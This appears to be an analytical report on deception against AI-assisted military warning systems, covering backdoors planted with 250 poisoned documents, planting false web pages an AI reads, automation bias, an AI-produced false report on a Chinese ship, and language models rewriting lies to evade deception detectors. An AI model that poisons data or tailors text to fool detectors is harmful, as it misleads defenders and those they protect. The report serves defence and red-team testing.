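In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team that included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a backdoor in large language models of several sizes. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger made the models produce gibberish. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but about the same number of corrupted documents was enough to plant the backdoor. Those documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

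Adding clean data is therefore a poor defence, and the percentage of data an operator has checked can be misleading. If the operator has verified 99.99 percent of ten million documents, 1,000 remain unchecked, four times as many as the attack needed.

The finding concerns a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models much smaller than today's leading ones. Teaching a model to overlook preparations for an invasion might take far more corrupted text. But any backdoor is hard to find, because a model that has one can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

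An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the US Defense Department pays for tools to catch fake images, video and audio while neglecting attacks on the models that analysts use to tell real from fake. It cites evidence from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the UK AI Security Institute that the training data of widely used models contains hostile content. It also says it is unclear whether the department has encountered the problem in its own systems. Finding hostile content in training data shows that an attacker could get it there, but only tests of the model can show whether the content changed its judgements.

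An attacker may not need access to the training data. Simpson points out that no real data exists for future wars, so developers will probably train military systems on simulations, which reflect what intelligence agencies believe about the enemy. An attacker who encourages a false belief can therefore get the defender to build it into the software. Simpson expects the attacker's advantage to fade as the system adjusts to how the enemy really behaves, but the first few days may be enough for a surprise attack.

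### Whether more sensors favour the defender

Jones's lemma holds that deception becomes harder as the number of channels outside the deceiver's control increases. It is named after R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a talk he gave at the CIA in 1993, Jones advised adding channels and making each one more sophisticated, so that a false signal would not match a real one.

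If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of fooling each of five channels, and the channels fail independently, the chance of fooling all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent.

The channels may not be independent, though. Five news sites can copy the same agency, or one language model can summarise the reports from every channel. If the attacker fools the part they share, all five fail together. In the table, the attacker still fools each channel half the time overall, but the portion of that risk that comes from the shared part varies.

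| Chance of fooling the shared part | Chance of fooling all five channels |
|---|---|
| 0% (nothing shared) | 3% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |

Sharing even a fairly reliable part between channels removes much of the benefit of having several. Jones described each channel as a chain of links. At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, the chain ran from radio operators through codebreakers and editors to people like him. Operators of a warning system can draw the chain for each of their channels, from sensor to alert, and mark every link that appears in more than one. A satellite image and an intercepted message aren't fully separate evidence if the same software interprets both.

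The 3 percent figure also depends on the defender believing the one channel that the attacker failed to fool. Heuer doubts this. He thinks people tend to explain away contrary evidence, and that this habit generally removes the danger that leaks and uncontrolled channels pose to a deceiver. If the defender explains away one dissenting channel, the attacker has to fool only four of the five, and the chance of success rises from 3 to 19 percent. If the defender explains away two, the chance is 50 percent, the same as with a single channel. Software that discards outliers or follows the majority can make the same mistake.

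Raising an alert whenever one channel disagrees with the others would also cause problems, because false alarms would be frequent. If each of the five channels wrongly indicates an attack in 5 percent of quiet weeks, at least one will do so in 23 percent of them. It is better to order a check, as with other contradictions. Disagreement will be common, because in the first example the attacker fools some channels but not others 94 percent of the time. Extra channels thus protect the defender from being confidently wrong, but they also produce more contradictions.

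Several channels of evidence can settle doubts quickly. In late 1943, American commanders suspected that Germany had invented the threat of flying bombs to distract the Allies from the Normandy landings. They sent the mathematician H. P. Robertson to examine the British evidence, which Jones had built up from sources that included agents, codebreakers and reconnaissance pilots. By Jones's account, it convinced Robertson within an hour that the threat was real. Germany began its flying-bomb campaign against London in June 1944.

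Before Ukraine's failed 2023 offensive, Russia learned where and roughly when the attack would come from leaked documents, public statements and Ukrainian communications, according to a report that Ryan and Singer quote. Ukraine had little control over the leaks or its partners' statements. But the Kursk operation a year later still surprised Russia, even though much of the force was hard to hide. Sensors showed where the troops were but not their purpose. Askew and Salinas find the same problem at Cannae in 216 BC, where the Roman commanders could see almost all of Hannibal's army and still marched into his trap.

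A large number of sensors may also amount to only one or two independent channels, and adding more doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force placed sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to process their data. According to an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the expensive project was mildly successful at best, and the enemy easily deceived it.

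### When fakes are cheap and consistent

Jones's lemma dates from a time when sending matching lies through several channels took a large staff. The deception before the Normandy landings needed double agents, radio operators, fake equipment, and planners who kept the stories consistent. Generative AI can now quickly produce matching text, images, video and even equipment sounds. Ryan and Singer also suggest that the side that hides may have an advantage, because it can design a deception using complete data about its own forces, while the other side must work with noisy and possibly false data.

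If AI raises the chance of fooling each of the five channels from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of fooling all of them rises from 3 to 33 percent. The defender would then need 16 independent channels to bring it back to about 3 percent, and few defenders could find that many.

AI makes fakes much cheaper when they reach the defender as files, such as social media posts, documents and recordings, but it helps attackers less with physical decoys. A fake brigade in a field still needs objects that give off heat, leave tracks and transmit by radio. Ryan and Singer think 3D printing could make such decoys quicker to build, but they say Ukraine has not used it widely for this. AI can also help the defender. Bendett expects it could eventually tell decoy drones from armed ones by their size, motor sound and flight pattern.

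For now, adding sensors probably favours the defender if they observe physical things in different ways. It is much less likely to help if the new sources are mainly online, because an attacker can plant one consistent story in a hundred of them.

### Choosing between three protections

**Provenance records** trace the origin and handling of all the system's data, not only its images. Defense One's recommendations for American military AI include protecting these records. The records work well against forged files and altered copies. They also help with training data, because if a supplier proves unreliable, the operators can find and remove everything it provided, then retrain the model. They can also keep the old model and compare how both versions respond to the same reports.

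The lack of a verifiable record is only weak evidence that a video is fake. If 20 percent of genuine videos have a record, and 1 percent of fakes have a forged one, a record is 20 times as likely with a genuine video as with a fake. But 80 percent of genuine videos and 99 percent of fakes have no record, so a missing record lowers the odds that a video is genuine by only about a fifth. A system that rejected every video without a record would lose four-fifths of the genuine ones. Records also don't help detect decoys, because a photograph of a wooden launcher can have a valid record.

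**Sensors of different kinds** are the best of the three against decoys, because the attacker has to match the real object's appearance, heat, radio signals and movements. A second camera adds much less, since smoke or a good paint job can defeat both cameras. An attacker can respond by making the real object emit less. According to the Modern War Institute's article on decoys, Ukraine's real Patriot air-defence units strictly limit their transmissions, which makes the decoys more convincing. A listener can't identify a wooden launcher by its silence if real launchers are usually silent too.

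**A held-back source** is one the attacker doesn't know about and so can't prepare for. In the earlier example, five channels have a shared part that gives the attacker a 50 percent chance of fooling them all. If a separate hidden source would expose the deception 70 percent of the time, adding it would cut the attacker's chance of success to 15 percent. Adding a sixth channel that used the same shared part would leave it at 50 percent.

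Such a source has to stay out of the main software, because anyone who breaks into that software could discover it. Few people should know about it, and its own operators shouldn't hear what the other channels have found. Jones warned that a source who is told too much of what you already know may slant later reports to match, and that the briefing may leak to the enemy. Using the source can also reveal it, as the United States found after showing India its satellite photographs.

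| | Decoys | False open sources | Corrupted training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | No help | Strong, if the data has records | Helps to find and remove it |
| Sensors of different kinds | Strong | Helps if the story has physical signs | Little help |
| Held-back source | Strong while secret | Strong while secret | Can reveal wrong judgements, but not their cause |

Most defenders should start with provenance records and a diagram of the links their channels share, since both cost little compared with a new sensor. If the diagram shows that every channel runs through one model, people or a separately trained model should next interpret at least one channel from the raw data. More sensors are worth buying once their data no longer has to pass through the same weak point. A held-back source is best saved for the few judgements that could decide a war, because each use makes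 the attacker more likely to learn about it.

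## Dividing judgement between the system and the people who use it

Even with clean data and independent channels, a warning system fails if people use its answers badly. They may accept a false answer without checking it, or ignore a true one because earlier answers were wrong. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for over-trust in a machine and "algorithm aversion" for unjustified distrust of one.

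People who trust a warning system too much may act on a false alert. They may also stop looking for an attack because the system hasn't raised an alert, and this second mistake is more useful to an attacker who wants surprise.

### Experiments on over-trust

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries. Each person saw ten aircraft, for 10 or 7 seconds each, and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

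On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all trials, including those where the AI was right. For trials where it was wrong, the researchers estimate rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after allowing for differences such as age and practice scores.

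Everyone in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them less likely to follow it. An analyst who sees the system's conclusion first may defer to it more often. The experiment also couldn't test whether people miss a threat when the AI gives no warning.

Over-trust depends heavily on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Defense One (2026) reports a finding from the Wharton business school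 that users of language models relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

A good record can make over-trust worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of over-trust with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. An attacker who saves their best deception until a system has had a long run of correct answers is therefore more likely to fool the operators too, because they may have stopped checking the system's answers.

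### Experiments on distrust

Israeli soldiers made the opposite error in a larger study. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract appears in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), and Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. This gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the information.

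The study measured willingness to approve a strike, so it doesn't show that the extra detail led to better decisions. An attacker who had planted the underlying data would benefit if the software displayed it. People in an experiment also know that their decisions won't kill anyone. Press reports said that Israeli officers using a real system, Lavender, sometimes approved targets in as little as 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

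Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, and the public in 45 percent. These figures probably exaggerate distrust, because the analysis seems to count people who were right from the start and didn't switch as rejecting correct advice. The 236 cadets did only about 520 easier trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516 of them, so it must include many where the cadet's first answer already matched the advice.

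Neither experiment gave people a long series of false alarms and then a real one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a frequent reason people stop using automated aids. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

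But professionals don't always stop responding to alerts after false alarms. Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied nearly 500 collision alerts at American air traffic control centres in 2009. Almost half were false, yet they found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored real ones or responded more slowly. Controllers can check an alert on radar in seconds, while an analyst may need days to find out whether an army is preparing for war. So distrust after false alarms is a bigger danger for a system that warns of war than for air traffic control, and it adds to the alert fatigue described earlier.

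Rejecting a system's correct assessment can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it. That September, Lillis and Cohen revealed on CNN that the report, which one of their sources said "almost started a war", was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it.

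Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and sent it out. By the time officials examined the report closely, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air.

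Accounts differ on who made the mistake and who found it. A summary attached to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, while the article itself blames the chatbot. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the problem. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's text, which says that officials discovered the problem and that the analyst had put the report together. CNN's version is the better evidence because the others retell it.

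The whole story rests on four anonymous sources. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. A Defense Department official refused to discuss specific intelligence reports with Ornedo for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026).

According to these accounts, the chatbot made the factual error, but the analyst passed on its conclusion without establishing that it was true, and others acted on it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) points out that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The Pentagon's principles require AI systems to be traceable, but the armed forces have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

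No attacker was involved, but one could use the same path:

| Step | What happened | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | The analyst had intelligence about the manifest | Falsify the manifest or shipping records |
| Interpreting | The chatbot combined several sources and misidentified the cargo | Publish false pages linking an ordinary product to weapons |
| Writing | AI put the findings into the standard format | Nothing, since the format already hides how weak the evidence is |
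| Acting | Forces prepared to board | Time the deception for a crisis, when people have less time to check |

A country that wanted the United States and China to fight could try planting false information on a web page that a warning system reads, without breaking into any classified system. If the warning system repeats the claim in a report, and another system treats that report and the original page as separate sources, the second system counts the same evidence twice. If the page has a likelihood ratio of 5, the two together would appear to have a ratio of 25.

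### RYAN and the demand for signs of war

People can also mislead a warning system by supplying the information it was set up to collect. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began looking worldwide for signs of a surprise attack, in a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

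Much of what we know about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He and the historian Christopher Andrew later published the KGB's instructions. Officers were to count lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings, watch the movements of officials, and report any rise in the price paid to blood donors, although donors in Britain were not paid.

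The KGB also had a computer model that weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, according to a secret 1990 review for the US president, which the government released in 2015. The KGB considered 60 percent enough for safety, and by 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45. It depended on weights that people had chosen and on reports from officers who knew what Moscow feared, so it was less precise than it looked.

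Gordievsky says his colleagues in London didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them and ignoring the request could harm their careers. Their reports increased Moscow's alarm, and Moscow asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later called the work "a burdensome waste of time", but he too followed orders.

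The same thing can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose 100 offices each look for 20 signs, and each sign has a 5 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary week. The chance that an office sees at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, so about 64 offices will have something to report although nothing is happening. If headquarters responds by doubling the list to 40 signs, the number rises to about 87. Software that counts these reports will show growing danger even though only the list has changed.

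To prevent this, offices should also report the signs they looked for and didn't find, along with how often each appears in a normal week. Officers need to be able to report "nothing unusual" without harming their careers. AI agents that search for indicators need the same rule, because telling an agent to find signs of attack encourages it to return some even when nothing is unusual.

### How dangerous was Able Archer?

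From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland increased their readiness. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

The 1990 American review concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It criticised earlier intelligence assessments for dismissing Soviet fears. One assessment, from May 1984, had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war.

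The historian Simon Miles defends a view closer to the earlier one in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using archives from former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, he argues that the alliance's intelligence services knew Able Archer was an exercise, and that RYAN was still at an early stage in 1983. The evidence for heightened readiness is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that anyone was close to ordering a strike, since a cautious commander might take the same steps during any large exercise. Important Soviet records remain closed, so Miles's case isn't conclusive either.

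Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response, which may have reduced the danger. The 1990 review called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he didn't know everything the Soviets were doing. If a rule had required American forces to match every Soviet increase in alert automatically, Soviet officers would have seen real preparations alongside the simulated ones.

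### Who may raise, lower or cancel an alert

The software and the analysts can share authority in several ways. In an invented example, the system misses 20 percent of attack preparations and the analysts miss 30 percent. Each raises a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet weeks, and their errors are independent.

| Who can raise an alert | Preparations missed | Quiet weeks with a false alert |
|---|---|---|
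| The software alone | 20% | 5% |
| Either one | 6% | About 10% |
| Only both together | 44% | 0.25% |

If the system and the people using it must agree before an alert is raised, an attacker can prevent the alert by fooling only one of them. Letting either raise an alert suits a defender who fears a surprise attack, as long as people respond first by checking the alert and taking small precautions. The same rule would be reckless if an alert led straight to a military strike.

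Cancelling an alert should be harder than raising one. If the software can cancel an analyst's alert, an attacker who corrupts its data can suppress a correct warning. Two people should have to agree to cancel, and at least one of them should have read the original evidence. They should also write down a harmless explanation that covers all the signs together. The Israeli officers had no such explanation on the night before 7 October. Lowering an alert by one level can require less, such as one officer's signature, because some precautions stay in place.

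Actions against another country need stricter rules than alerts do. Before anyone boards a ship, someone outside the unit that wrote the report should check the evidence. IAPS notes that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets, so the directive doesn't supply these rules.

### Whether people judge before seeing the answer

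The 6 percent in the table depends on the analysts thinking independently. Suppose they see the software's answer first, and half the time accept its judgement that nothing is happening. The software misses 20 percent of preparations, and the analysts miss half of those by accepting its judgement and 30 percent of the rest. Together they miss 0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 13 percent, of all preparations, so the defender pays for the analysts without getting their full benefit.

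Analysts can reduce their over-reliance on the software by writing down a probability before it shows its own, a measure listed in *Trusting the Tool*. This also leaves a record of whose judgement was better, which defenders need to decide how much to trust each. But analysts may then defend their first answer too stubbornly, so they should have to explain any large disagreement with the software, whether or not they change their minds.

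Nobody has time to do this for every report. It makes most sense for alerts that would lead to an expensive response, and for a random sample of the cases the software rated harmless.

### Whether analysts see the raw evidence

Independent judgement is worth little if the software has already chosen what the analyst reads. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that within a couple of years AI would help the agency's analysts "draft key judgments". Graves, who quotes Ellis, wants agencies to record which intelligence products each AI agent helped shape, so that they can reconsider the judgements in those products if the agent proves unreliable.

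At a minimum, each claim in a report should link to the original image, message or document, and the report should mark every conclusion that AI drew. In the ship case, if a chatbot inferred nuclear components that the manifest didn't mention, a reader could then have seen this. The links must be quick to use. *Trusting the Tool* explains that showing people an AI's reasons reduces over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone, but can increase it in other cases.

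Much raw evidence is in foreign languages or needs special training to interpret, and giving more people access to it makes leaks more likely. A defender can limit access to a few analysts for each subject, who can see all the evidence on it.

### What the safeguards cost in time

Every safeguard gives an attacker another chance to cause delay. Suppose an alert comes 12 hours before the decision deadline, and the defender carries out these steps one after another:

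| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| An analyst judges the evidence without seeing the software's answer | 0.5 |
| The analyst checks the raw evidence | 3 |
| A second officer reviews the result | 1 |
| Ministers gather and prepare to decide | 8 |
| Total | 12.5 |

If the defender finishes the checks before calling the ministers, the decision comes half an hour after the 12-hour deadline, even without interference. If the defender calls the ministers as soon as the alert arrives, the checks finish while the ministers are gathering, and the ministers can decide after 8 hours. An attacker might then plant a contradiction that adds 5 hours to the check of the raw evidence. The checks would take 9.5 hours, which still leaves 2.5 hours before the deadline. With the same delay, doing the steps in sequence would take 17.5 hours.

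Ministers will sometimes gather for false alarms, and after enough of these they may come more slowly. Officials can reduce this problem by calling them only for serious alerts and letting commanders take easily reversed steps in the meantime. Requiring two people to agree before cancelling does not delay a response, because preparations continue while they discuss it.

An attacker can also slow the checks by flooding the team with alerts, so the defender should set a time limit for each check and decide in advance what happens if the check isn't finished in time. An alert that calls for defensive precautions should stay in force until someone has good reason to cancel it. Boarding a ship or striking a target should wait until someone has finished the check.

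## Testing the system against an attacker who adapts

A defender still needs evidence that its chosen division of work between software and people would catch an attack. The usual test is to run the software on past crises and count how many attacks it would have caught. This overstates how well the software would work, because the attackers in those crises weren't trying to fool it. Egypt designed its 1973 exercise to deceive Israeli analysts, and the Diplomacy players were lying to each other before researchers tried a detector on their messages. A language model also has an unfair advantage on famous cases, because its training data probably includes the outcomes.

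### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. A classifier is software that sorts cases into groups, and here the people it sorts can change their behaviour in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

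The model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant knows the rule and can give up some of its payoff to change what the rule measures. Jury succeeds when its decision is correct for Contestant as it was before the change. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will give up as much as 2 to be accepted. An attacker will likewise spend on concealment up to what it expects to gain from it.

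Suppose a warning system combines its indicators into one score a week. The scores average 0 in quiet weeks and 3 when an attacker is preparing to strike, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 1 of their average. With an alarm threshold of 2, the system catches 84 percent of attack preparations and raises a false alarm in 2.3 percent of quiet weeks. Testing the system on past cases would give these figures.

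Now the attacker learns which indicators matter and hides enough to lower its score by 0.7. Detection falls to 62 percent. Quiet weeks look the same as before, so the operators have no sign that anything is wrong. If they find out, they can lower the threshold to 1.3, which restores detection to 84 percent but raises the false alarm rate to 9.7 percent. Over 10,000 weeks, 100 of them with attacks, that means about 958 false alarms instead of 225.

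The lower threshold also helps an attacker who wants to cause false alarms. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that staged activity can raise a quiet week's score by 0.7.

| | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, no hiding | 84% | 96% |
| Attacks caught, with hiding | 62% | 84% |
| False alarms in ordinary quiet weeks | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| False alarms in weeks with staged activity | 9.7% | 27.4% |

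The school might lose much less than the defender by moving its threshold, because the parents of good pupils can buy books too. If everyone can afford the same number of extra books, the school can raise its requirement by that number and admit the same children as before. Peaceful states have less reason to try to look peaceful, so the defender's false alarms rise when it moves its threshold. Some of these states could still announce their exercises early and invite observers. If this lowered every quiet week's score by 0.7, false alarms at the threshold of 1.3 would fall back to 2.3 percent.

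Moving one threshold is easy, but a real system has many indicators, which differ in how hard they are to fake. Hardt and colleagues proved that when this difficulty varies in certain ways, no fast method can always get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that no fast method can always find even a rule that small changes wouldn't improve. A defender therefore can't count on computing the best rule and has to test the one it has.

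### Measuring what it costs to fake an indicator

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They guessed how much each change to a post would hurt a spammer. Adding words does little harm, for example, but removing a link may defeat the purpose of the post. Their classifier beat a standard one even when their guesses were somewhat wrong and the spammers adapted only a little. However, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing real ones.

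*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which an app recorded how 1,557 people used their phones. In some weeks the app paid them to change one behaviour, such as sending more texts, which showed how easily they could fake each behaviour. An extra cent of reward per text produced about 25 more texts, while an extra cent for each person called during working hours produced half an extra call. Complex patterns, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to fake than simple averages.

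The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the software classified as, for instance, high earners. Participants who didn't know the software's rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Revealing the rule cut the predictive performance of standard methods by an average of 23 percent, while a method that gave less weight to easily faked behaviours lost only about 8 percent. Phone use explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income between people, so the size of these losses may not carry over to a warning system. A defender can more easily borrow the study's way of measuring costs, by asking its own officers to fake each indicator and record what they spend.

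Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the common practice of retraining a model periodically as people adapt to it. The model's performance could improve slowly or never settle, because each new version gave people something new to exploit.

Giving less weight to an indicator that is informative but easy to fake wastes information. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds spot checks to the model so that such an indicator can stay in use. In its example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a qualification, which lowers their payoff by 0.6, or lie about assets, which lowers it by 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than getting the loan. If the lender checks 20 percent of claims, lying lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, so the applicant gains nothing by lying instead of earning the qualification, as in the inspection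 game described earlier.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the defender should check just often enough to deter faking, because more checks would deter nobody else and each one could wrongly accuse an honest applicant. They also show that the rule and the checks depend on each other. The more weight a system gives to an indicator, the more an attacker gains by faking it, and the more often the defender has to check it.

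### The RAID experiments

Expert review of a system's output tests it less well than an opponent would. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, describe CADET, a program that planned US Army ground operations. Nine officers graded its plans alongside plans by human staff, without knowing which were which. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4. The officers never felt that CADET's plans took too little account of the enemy, although the program did not reason about deception.

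The US military's research agency, DARPA, then funded RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which ran from 2004 to 2008. This software predicted what enemy fighters in a city would do next and flagged possible deceptions. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two 2005 experiments in which people fought simulated battles of about two hours. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could use any tactics. The opposing commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four. Nobody told the insurgent players which they were facing, and they couldn't work it out.

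The insurgent players attempted nine feints, of which RAID identified four and the staff three. This difference means very little, because if the software and the staff were equally good, the software would still identify more feints about 40 percent of the time by luck. Four out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent. The experimenters would have needed roughly 300 feints each for the software and the staff to tell a real difference of this size from chance.

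The result is also limited because both sides could see where all the forces were. Ownby and Kott don't report how often RAID or the staff mistook an honest move for a feint, and a system that called every move a feint would have caught all nine. The insurgent players didn't know whether they were facing the software or the staff, which made the comparison fair but stopped them from adapting to the software.

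*Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes later, more realistic games in which the commander's side began with information on only 20 to 25 percent of the enemy. Both RAID and the staff had to estimate where the rest were. In 60 percent of RAID's estimates, at least half of the enemy's positions were within 76 metres of a predicted one. The corresponding distance for the staff was 115 metres. The insurgent players still didn't know when they were facing software.

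Kott and Milks argue that testers should compare a system with human experts who have the same information, because the system's error rate depends on how skilful the deceiver is. A more skilful deceiver should make the task harder for both the system and the experts, but this assumes that the deception isn't tailored to one of them.

### Opponents who aim at the detector

Newer experiments with lie detectors show how much it matters whom or what an attack is meant to fool. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 505 personal stories, about half of them invented. A simple detector based on which words appeared was right 64 percent of the time, and its accuracy didn't fall when a language model rewrote the invented stories to sound true to people. The simple detector seemed more robust than a more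 sophisticated one, whose accuracy dropped from 78 to 71 percent in one version of the test.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite each story, telling it which ten word stems mattered most to the simple detector and how the detector had scored the story. After this rewriting, the detector was right 51 percent of the time, about as good as guessing, compared with 63 percent when the rewriting was aimed at human readers. People could tell true stories from false ones slightly better than chance when the rewriting was aimed at the detector, but not when it was aimed at them. Because the choice of attack can make either the software or the people look better, a fair comparison needs attacks aimed at each.

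In that experiment the language model had only one try at each story. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave attackers up to ten tries and showed them the detector's verdict and confidence after each. The attackers were people recruited online and the language model Llama 3.3. They worked only on statements that the detector had judged correctly with at least 80 percent confidence.

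| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 53% | 91% |
| True statements that passed as lies | 52% | 4% |

The language model got 54 percent of the lies past the detector on its first attempt, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have badly underestimated the danger. The people's success at making true statements look false also matters for a warning system, because an attacker may want to do the same to a true report. The language model failed at this, but that offers limited reassurance because the model, Llama 3.3, is much weaker than current models and had no examples to work from.

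Even rewriting with no intention to deceive got 35 percent of the lies past the detector. Pfründer and colleagues warn that translating or summarising a lie could have the same effect. A warning system that translates reports before checking them may remove the signs it is meant to detect, so it should check the original text as well.

Both experiments used everyday stories, and the later one attacked a single detector. There appears to be no published test in which an opponent repeatedly adapts to a working military warning system. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (March 2025) announced a programme called SABER because DARPA lacked a well-developed way to test AI already deployed on the battlefield for weaknesses. Its red team, a group that plays the attacker, will attack such systems in a series of exercises over 24 months. DARPA's *SABER* page says the security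 risks "remain largely unknown", since researchers have mostly tried attacks in tightly controlled settings. BAE Systems, a defence company, has a $3.9 million contract for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). SABER concentrates on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, so defenders who rely on warning systems will need their own tests.

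### A test procedure

The experiments above suggest the following procedure:

1. Test the software together with the analysts and the officials who would act on an alert, and hold them to realistic deadlines. Use a separate copy of the system, so that the red team's false reports don't end up in the real one.
2. Give one red team only what an attacker could know, using the list of exposed indicators and channels that the operators have already made. Give a second team full access to the software. The difference between their results shows how much the defender depends on secrecy.
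3. Let both teams see the reactions an attacker would see, such as aircraft taking off.
4. Give each team a budget and a price for every action. Otherwise it can stage a hundred exercises that no real army could afford.
5. Play repeated rounds. After each one, the red team can change its methods and the defenders can retrain the software or move the threshold. When the red team stops improving, bring in a new one, because the defenders may have learned only the first team's habits.
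6. Run each scenario with and without the deception, using different analysts of similar experience. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the deception.

Many of the runs should include no attack, and the defenders shouldn't know which ones. If every run includes an attack, they will learn to raise an alert every time. The share of runs with an attack doesn't have to match the real base rate, because testers can measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately and combine them with the base rate afterwards.

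The red team should test provoked alarms, planted contradictions and false reassurance in separate trials, because a change that helps against one can leave the system more vulnerable to another. In the example above, lowering the threshold to 1.3 catches more hidden attacks but nearly triples the false alarms from staged activity. The team should also include comparison runs in each trial to detect overcorrection.

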